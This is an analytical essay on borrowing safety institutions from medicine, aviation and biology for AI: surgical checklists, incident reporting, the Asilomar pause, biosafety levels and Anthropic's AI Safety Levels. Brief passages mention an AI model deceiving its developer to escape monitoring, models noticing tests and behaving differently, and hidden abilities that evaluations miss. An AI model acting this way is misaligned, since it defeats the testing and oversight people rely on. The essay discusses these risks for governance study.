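Scotland provides some of the best evidence on trends. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Before the checklist, the death rate after surgery was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such change, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

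Most researchers have not recorded the information needed to settle this question. In *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, Armstrong, Dutescu and colleagues reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% gave any description of how teams carried out the checklist. Those studies showed clearer benefits for communication and teamwork than for patients.

The checklist probably prevents some complications where teams use it as intended. The Ontario study is a fairly good test of a different policy, which is requiring hospitals to report that they use the checklist.

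### What hospitals copied from incident reporting

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation on a far larger scale. By 2016, staff had reported 1.7 million incidents to the national system of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and about a fifth of them were falls (Macrae, 2016, *The problem with incident reporting*). The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, its second-busiest year in a decade.

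Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied airline safety, argues that health services misunderstood what the reports were for. Early reformers used the example of an "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a faulty orange wire in one aircraft, a report can lead every airline to check the same wire in every aircraft of that type. But the report only starts this process. Somebody has to investigate why the wire failed and get the airlines to act. Aviation had been investigating accidents for decades before it set up reporting systems, but healthcare had nothing similar.

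Hospitals collected reports and analysed them as statistics. Macrae thinks these statistics are close to useless as a measure of safety, because reports cover only a tiny fraction of the harm done to patients. A fall in reports about a hazard could mean that it has gone away or that staff have got used to it. Many reports about the same problem may even be a bad sign, since they suggest that nobody fixed it after the first few.

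Hospital staff often report incidents to their own managers, who may want to keep bad news from senior management or may use a report to discipline someone. Airlines typically have a separate safety team that handles reports and answers to the board. Many hospital reporting systems also provide very little feedback, so staff learn that reporting changes nothing.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, defends the reports themselves. In it, a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from family doctors and other primary care staff describes a method for drawing lessons from them. The group agrees with Macrae that simply aiming for more reports is a mistake. The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, because reading 50,000 reports closely is a form of investigation, and most hospitals were not doing it.

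A reporting system can handle a large number of reports if qualified people read them. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Two people with relevant experience had read each report and decided whether it deserved more work. A hospital that copies only the reporting form leaves out this review, which takes more work to set up and run than the form does.

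### The tool and the system behind it

The checklist and the reporting form are easier to copy than the briefings, the analysts and the legal protection, which are less visible from outside and cost more. Results from Ontario's hospitals are a small piece of evidence about which of these elements matter. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version of the checklist, nine wrote their own and four used the WHO's, but results did not vary much between versions, so copying the wording more faithfully would probably not have helped.

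Hospitals can recreate some of the conditions that support aviation safety. England, for example, set up an independent body to investigate serious patient safety incidents, which started work in 2017. They cannot recreate others. Surgeons, unlike pilots, are not in physical danger when something goes wrong, so hospitals need another way to make teams take the checklist seriously. Patients also vary more than aircraft of the same model, so investigators can learn little from one frail man's fall on the way to the bathroom about why the next patient will fall.

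The orange wire has counterparts in medicine, mostly where hospitals share equipment or supplies. Macrae's examples of successful learning include a 2008 warning about hydrogen peroxide in the water used for kidney dialysis. Reporting systems are more likely to work for hazards like this than for falls.

### Incident reporting for AI

In this respect, AI is closer to aviation than medicine is. Everyone using a given version of a model has the same software, so a fault that one person finds may affect millions of others, and the developer can often fix it for all of them at once.

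The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, cites aviation's records of past failures as a precedent. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group the reports, mostly news stories, by event. The database is useful, but it will rarely include a near miss that only the developer saw, and the editors cannot inspect a company's internal logs. MITRE, a US non-profit that also runs an aviation safety data exchange, launched a scheme in 2024 that lets organisations share AI incidents anonymously. However, participation is voluntary and MITRE cannot grant immunity.

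Two laws go further by making reports compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

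| What aviation has | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of near misses | Few; most categories require actual harm | Few; the definition centres on actual harm |
| No penalty for honest mistakes that people report | No | No |
| A recipient that does not punish | Partly; the attorney general enforces the law | No; the AI Office also enforces the law |
| An independent accident investigator | No | No |
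| Warnings to others in the industry | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | No regular bulletin required |

The most important gap in both laws is near misses. ASRS excludes accidents and exists to collect reports of the events that come before them, whereas both laws mainly cover events in which the harm has already happened. One exception is that California's law also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

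California also protects some employees from retaliation if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. This is valuable, but AI companies get none of the protection that the FAA gives pilots who admit a mistake. They therefore have a reason to read the definition of an incident as narrowly as they can, much as Ontario's hospitals had a reason to read "compliance" broadly.

Legislators could copy the FAA's waiver of penalties and apply it to AI companies that promptly report accidental near misses. Confidentiality would be harder to copy. NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous by removing the name and date, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, so a detailed report would often reveal which one sent it.

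## From the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA to later research pauses

When a technology has few developers, anonymous reporting is difficult, but a pause may be easier to agree on. In 1974 a small group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their most promising experiments, and as far as anyone could tell at the time, everyone complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume the experiments. Since then, people worried about other technologies have called for similar conferences.

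### From a phone call to federal rules

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have combined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

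By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. Biologists who heard about this at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead the work. A year later, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

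*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) is the fullest account of that meeting. Fredrickson became director of NIH soon after the meeting. NIH paid most of the costs. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Specialists in each kind of experiment worried that outsiders would restrict their work. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed rules.

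Two developments helped the scientists at Asilomar agree. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for weakening the bacteria so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might sue the scientists and which government agencies might take over. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

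The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment and a group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
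| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened organisms | Putting unidentified pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, organisms tested to confirm that they cannot spread | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic |
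| Too high for now | None judged sufficient | Copying toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens |

The scientists at Asilomar admitted that they assigned experiments to containment levels largely by guesswork, and they expected to revise the assignments. They wanted the rules to be strictest at the beginning.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but passed none.

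In 1977 scientists at another conference concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. NIH loosened its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in December 1978 and added a procedure for changing them. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools were teaching them.

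### Why biologists could agree

In 1975, few people had the skills to do recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg could gather a large share of them in one chapel. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, classes genetic engineering as a technology without high barriers to entry. This is fair for equipment, since the work needed only a laboratory bench, but scarce skills were still a barrier in 1975.

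NIH could also turn an agreement into a rule almost at once, without a new law, because a researcher who broke the guidelines could lose a grant. It even funded some leading laboratories in Europe, although most foreign researchers answered to their own governments.

Brenner's weakened bacteria gave the participants an option they could agree on other than a ban or unrestricted research. Berg and his colleagues thought such organisms could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they also told researchers to test this before relying on it.

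Few participants had much money at stake. Fredrickson's list includes only about six people from companies or company-funded institutes. Some money was at stake, because Stanford had applied in November 1974 to patent a gene-splicing method developed by two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. But Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to exploit the method, did not exist until 1976.

The scientists also expected worse rules if they failed to agree. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes David Baltimore, one of the organisers, who in 1974 described the planned meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Berg has said, in friendlier terms, that the participants did not want to leave the rules to others.

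In 2004 people were proposing new Asilomar conferences on stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, predicted that such a conference was "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". In 1975 the researchers themselves had raised the alarm about a danger to health, and they proposed a plan before their opponents had organised. The newer disputes involved economic self-interest and religious or ethical disagreements that a panel of experts could not settle. Berg was not writing about AI or the climate, but his objection about self-interest applies strongly to AI, and his objection about religious and ethical disagreements applies strongly to altering the climate.

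### The climate meeting of 2010

In March 2010, scientists, lawyers and others went to Asilomar to discuss climate intervention, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They borrowed the venue and the idea that researchers should propose rules for their own work. That November the organisers published five principles, including openness, independent assessment and public consent.

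Few groups were doing this research, and companies had little invested in it, though critics objected to the organisers' links with a firm that had hoped to sell carbon credits by fertilising the ocean. The missing condition was a dominant funder, since no agency paid for enough of the work to make the principles binding the next day, as NIH had done for recombinant DNA research.

Laboratory precautions cannot answer many opponents' objections to outdoor tests of solar geoengineering. A small test releases so little material that it hardly needs containing, but these opponents worry about where the research could lead. In 2021 a Harvard group called off a balloon flight in Sweden, which would have tested equipment without releasing any particles, after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The group had accepted a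 norm of consultation, but that norm did not restrain people outside its research community. In 2022 the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission.

### The AI principles and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. The participants endorsed 23 principles, which cover ethics, the sharing of benefits and an arms race in autonomous weapons. This scope was more ambitious than that of the biologists in 1975. But the participants did not name any experiment that laboratories should postpone, so it was hard to show that a company had broken the principles.

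The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much closer in form to the biologists' letter of 1974. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months so that experts could develop shared safety rules. They called on governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree to it.

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Some signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA were giving up their own next experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking other people to stop their work.

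No leading company announced a pause. By late 2026 developers had released several generations of more capable models, and no government had imposed the moratorium. The letter may have made governments pay more attention to the risks, but many other events in 2023, including the spread of ChatGPT, could explain the same attention.

Fewer organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023 than could splice genes in 1975, so the number of laboratories cannot explain the failure. The other three conditions were absent. Private investors paid for the work, so no public funder could withdraw its grants. Biologists could continue their research with crippled bacteria, which greatly reduced the danger, but AI developers had no equivalent. Any company that paused also stood to lose customers and investment to rivals that kept going. Berg had warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late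 for scientists to act once corporate researchers dominated a field.

Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very dangerous. Asilomar itself is poor support for this, because its organisers relied on a small community and a shared source of money, which widely accessible AI would lack.

### Later pauses in biology

Even within biology, pauses have had mixed results. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but extended the pause to a year. The two teams at the centre of the dispute both had NIH funding, so this case was close to the original pause on recombinant DNA research.

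CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, was in use in laboratories around the world by 2015, when scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. When prominent scientists proposed another moratorium in 2019, many other leading scientists opposed it, partly because they disagreed about the ethics.

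The latest campaign concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread through people, animals and plants.

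In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Several of them had worked towards creating mirror cells, which gave the warning some of the same credibility as Berg's. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the subject.

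Some of the conditions that helped the Asilomar pause work also hold for mirror life. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, few groups have the skills to try, and companies have little to gain from the organism itself. Public agencies and charities pay for much of the relevant research, although no single funder is as dominant as NIH was for recombinant DNA research.

The main difference is that biologists at Asilomar used graded containment to let most experiments resume, while the mirror life group does not trust containment, since a single escape might be irreversible. The group has in effect kept the 1975 category of experiments that nobody should do and dropped the four containment levels for permitted work. A ban of this kind is harder to sustain, because researchers get nothing in exchange for accepting it and it has no obvious end.

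Deciding where the ban should begin is also difficult. Mirror molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make these molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The 1974 signatories, by contrast, could describe the experiments they feared in two short paragraphs and leave most related work unrestricted.

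By 2026 the campaign had persuaded many scientists but had not produced a binding international ban. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, described scientists still pushing in June to ban or heavily restrict the research. In July Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quoted the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with the title, but added that prevention was proving harder than one might think. In October Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026) reported another appeal by scientists against making mirror bacteria. No one has made them, but that is not yet evidence that the campaign has worked, because no one could have made them before it either.

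| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Climate intervention, 2010 | AI pause, 2023 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups able to do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dominant public funder | Yes, in the US | No | No | No, but public funders matter |
| Technical containment | Weakened bacteria | Beside the point for small tests | None agreed | Not trusted |
| Small commercial stake | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes, for whole organisms |
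| Result | Pause, then binding rules for grant holders | Voluntary principles | No pause | Wide agreement, no binding ban |

Four cases can't show which condition matters most. They do show that having few developers is not enough.

### What the original achieved

All these borrowers assume that Asilomar worked. Whether it did depends on what it was supposed to do.

The Asilomar conference can't be credited with preventing an epidemic. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and he accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. Fredrickson argues that nobody should use this hindsight to judge the conference, which is fair to the participants, who had almost no data. But anyone who wants to borrow their method needs to know whether it protects people when the danger is real, and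 the record of a harmless technology can't show that. It shows only that scientists can stop briefly, agree on cautious rules and loosen them as they learn more.

The pause was less complete than its reputation suggests. Berg and Singer write that scientists "universally observed" it. This may be true of laboratories that published their work, but the Soviet Union had recently started a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and at the end of the conference one of them spoke of an undivided scientific community.

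Critics have long complained that the Asilomar agenda left out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and Singer reply that the choice was "deliberate", because the meeting was short and such uses seemed remote. That defence is reasonable for gene therapy, which was many years away, but weaker for weapons, as the Soviet programme shows. In June 1982, NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter, although that treaty had no inspectors.

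The narrow agenda probably helped the participants reach agreement. In four days, they could settle the technical question of how much containment an experiment needed. If they had also tried to settle the morality of genetic engineering, they might have ended with something like the 2017 AI principles. Organizers who copy Asilomar but broaden the agenda to cover what it omitted may therefore lose one of the things that made it succeed.

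The public was largely absent as well. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group. Its signatories argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Sixteen journalists attended, but they had to agree not to publish anything until the meeting ended.

Berg recalled that the Asilomar conference increased public trust and settled the matter before lasting opposition could form. Fredrickson, who had to defend the guidelines, recalled "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety", with angry town meetings and lawsuits. The record of bills in Congress and local ordinances fits Fredrickson's account better.

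In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, historians argue that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how Americans came to govern recombinant DNA technology. (They also write, mistakenly, that the conference recommended extending the moratorium, when it voted to resume most of the work.) Their main example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, where the mayor held a public hearing on the research the evening NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976. A review board then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists and staged debates. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went further than the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

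Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The historians credit the trust that these hearings built, but the city already had two of the world's leading research universities, which may be enough to explain it. The ordinance at least did not drive the industry away. NIH also widened participation in December 1978, when it added fourteen members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

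The organisers of later meetings have mostly copied the expert conference, which was the quickest and easiest part of this history. Scientists at Asilomar agreed on a statement in less than four days. Researchers in Cambridge needed two more years, and much argument with people who had not been invited to Asilomar, to get rules that their neighbours accepted.

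## From laboratory biosafety to AI safety levels

The scientists at Asilomar matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes use a similar scale, known as biosafety levels. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic modeled its rules for building more powerful systems on that scale, but in February 2026 it gave up on defining the upper levels of its own scale.

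### How biosafety levels work

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published their biosafety manual in 1984. By then, researchers had found reports of 4,079 infections caught in laboratories between 1930 and 1978, which caused 168 deaths. The true number of infections was higher, because many laboratories did not report cases. In one laboratory, a worker grew *Brucella* bacteria on an open bench by mistake, and eight of the 26 people there became infected.

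The descriptions of microbes below follow the fifth edition of the CDC and NIH manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2007). The examples and precautions are typical.

| Level | Microbes | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy people ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, hand-washing |
| 2 | Cause illness of varying severity, through the mouth, skin or eyes | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
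| 3 | Can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal illness | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in cabinets, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Life-threatening, can infect through the air, no treatment | Ebola virus | Sealed suits or sealed cabinets, showers, filtered air |

To choose a biosafety level, laboratory staff first assign the microbe to one of four risk groups, based on how easily it infects people, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Under the NIH's definitions, a microbe that causes lethal disease belongs in the third group if doctors may be able to treat it and in the fourth if they usually can't.

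Staff then consider the work itself, especially whether it will throw droplets into the air, so a microbe's risk group alone doesn't determine the biosafety level. Staff can handle ordinary blood samples containing HIV at level 2, but growing the virus in large, concentrated amounts requires level 3. Setting the level too low endangers people, but CDC and NIH warn that setting it too high can also backfire, because staff may bypass precautions that seem unnecessary.

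### What Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need.

| Level | Capabilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
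| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Protection against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that can stop most criminal groups, expert attempts to extract dangerous help that fail |
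| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed its own newest model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic planned to determine a model's level by testing it every three months, and also each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model if methods had not improved. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute short of real danger. Since this margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model that triggered no warning at one test could not reach the danger point before the next, provided that the tests worked. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

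AI safety levels kept much of the biosafety approach. Precautions rise with the hazard, and each level adds to the one below. Treatability also had a counterpart, in that a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. But Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's level just because a competitor had released something equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

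The biggest change from biosafety levels was a second set of safeguards for deployment. A laboratory keeps its Ebola samples locked up, whereas an AI company wants to sell millions of people access to its model. Anthropic therefore needed rules for releasing a model as well as for containing it. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, still have to be kept secret, much as samples are kept locked up, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safety training.

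Anthropic also pointed out that the analogy is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built. The company compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

### What remains of the levels

The policy changed several times before the major rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using the levels to classify models and kept them only as names for sets of safeguards. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet measure one reliably. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise to define each level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a significant admission, because a system of safety levels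 depends on such grouping.

ASL-3 went fairly well. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost and that the policy had pushed its staff to build them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. It uses the levels only as labels for existing safeguards, such as the "ASL-3 protections" that Anthropic still promises to maintain, and there is no ASL-4. Anthropic found a list of required controls "overly rigid" for more capable systems, and the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could replace scarce weapons experts,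 its developer should argue convincingly that using or stealing it would not make even well-funded attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.
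- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The last two reasons led Anthropic to change its commitments, which matters more than the labels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a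 research centre on AI governance, concluded that on balance it was better to be honest about these limits than to retain promises the company would not keep.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace. Biosafety had never faced this problem. A university that can't afford a level 4 laboratory doesn't work with Ebola, and the world is no less safe if it stays out. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but the biosafety levels did have a support factor that the ASLs lacked, since a laboratory could obey its level without worrying about what other laboratories did.

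Dropping the lists, however, brought Anthropic closer to current biosafety practice. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* states that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions, and it makes risk assessment the core principle. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* likewise begins with risk assessment and then sets out core requirements. Biologists can still look up a known microbe in a published summary of its hazards, whereas Anthropic's staff have no such reference for a model they have just trained.

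### Is biology an unhelpful analogy?

While the ASLs were still in their original form, Manheim (2024) argued in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological risk and AI risk were "much more compelling" than the similarities. He grouped the differences under three headings.

The *attack surface* is everything through which a danger can do harm. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are studied intensively. AI could also do harm through computer systems, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy, few of which have adapted to resist attack. One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that immunologists would call their field well understood. Manheim replied that biologists at least have recognised ways to get an answer, even if these are expensive, while nobody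 can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

On *mitigation*, Manheim noted that health services have long experience of fighting epidemics, that laboratories have greatly reduced their accident rates, and that a treaty bans biological weapons. By contrast, methods for limiting harm from AI were mostly theoretical, and at most a few thousand people were working on them.

Under *standards*, he observed that doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. Researchers mostly accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally. He wrote that AI had no agreement about what to report, no body to receive reports and no requirement to follow safety standards, and that many AI researchers opposed having any.

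Manheim's conclusion was milder than his title. He called the disanalogies "a reminder and a caution against analogizing", but he did not think they alone ruled out using similar strategies for both dangers.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. He joked that Manheim seemed to be calculating a "General Factor of Analogizability". Byrnes thought there was no answer to whether he and Manheim are more alike than different, because they are extremely similar in heart anatomy and probably quite different in their taste in films. A difference counts against a comparison only when the speaker's point depends on the two things being alike in that respect.

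Byrnes worried that people would use the post to dismiss good arguments. For example, someone might observe that governments underinvested in pandemic defences even after COVID-19, and infer that they might also neglect AI after a serious warning. Pointing out that pathogens have a smaller attack surface doesn't answer that argument. Someone else might argue that publishing a powerful AI system for everyone to use could be as reckless as publishing a recipe for a pandemic. This argument relies only on the premise that some information is too dangerous to spread, so a critic would have to show that the AI system isn't dangerous in that way.

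Manheim agreed that an ideal reasoner could keep these uses apart, but said real people weren't doing so. In his experience, speakers either drew the comparison carefully and discussed the differences, or drew it badly. He was happy with specific claims, such as that COVID-19 shows the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but strongly opposed general ones, such as that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are".

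By the end, Manheim and Byrnes disagreed about less than their tone suggested. Manheim offered to call biorisk "Misleading as a General Analogy", and Byrnes thought this an improvement. Byrnes is right about the logic, for the same reason that counting similarities fails in general. Manheim's remaining point is about audiences, and he supported it only with his own experience. If he is right, speakers have a reason to say which feature they are borrowing, but it would be odd for an engineer or a regulator to give up a useful safeguard because other people might misunderstand where it came from.

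### What the levels depend on

We can apply Byrnes's test to the ASLs by asking what a system of levels needs. Staff must be able to judge the hazard before anyone is exposed to it, the hazard must stay roughly the same afterwards, and the precautions at each level must be able to contain it.

Most items on Manheim's list don't affect these conditions. The lack of AI standards, for instance, is no argument against borrowing standards, since they were borrowed to fill that gap. The larger attack surface matters only indirectly. A locked laboratory works whichever organ a virus attacks, but an AI company needs a separate test for each kind of harm. In 2023 Anthropic concentrated on two kinds, misuse and autonomous copying.

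The difference that most weakens the analogy is in verification, which Manheim raised in reply to a reader. A pathogen's hazard can be measured and is fairly stable. Microbiologists estimate that about ten inhaled particles of *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, are enough to infect someone. The figure is uncertain, but better lab equipment won't make a frozen sample more infectious.

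By contrast, testers have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, a process AI researchers call elicitation. A model may refuse a question it could answer, or fail at a task it could do if told to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests left out step-by-step reasoning and another basic technique, picking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But it had acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do, so passing a test shows only that these testers did not find the ability.

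The hazard also changes after the test, because developers give a finished model new tools and users find better ways to prompt it. In remarks for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic compared the problem to a new car that might spontaneously gain the ability "to fire a rocket boost". That year the company tried to allow for such changes by counting a model as ASL-3 if further training, for less than 1% of the original training cost, could make it dangerous. This was a sensible correction, but Anthropic had to guess which methods people would invent.

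More capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which pathogens can't do, although they can surprise scientists in other ways. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

Testing is also slow. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with biology. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

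Newly engineered microbes are a closer parallel to AI models than Ebola is. CDC and NIH warn in their manual that risk assessment for such microbes "can be difficult or incomplete", and that several researchers had unexpectedly made microbes more virulent. They also caution that a microbe may be hazardous even if infected animals don't infect their cagemates, because some microbes that rarely spread between caged animals have infected many laboratory workers. Both warnings apply almost word for word to testing AI models. CDC and NIH advised considering extra safeguards until more data arrive and continuing to update the assessment. Anthropic says it has done something similar by adding safeguards when test results were ambiguous. The manual's paragraph on engineered organisms may therefore have been a better model for Anthropic to borrow than the four-level table.

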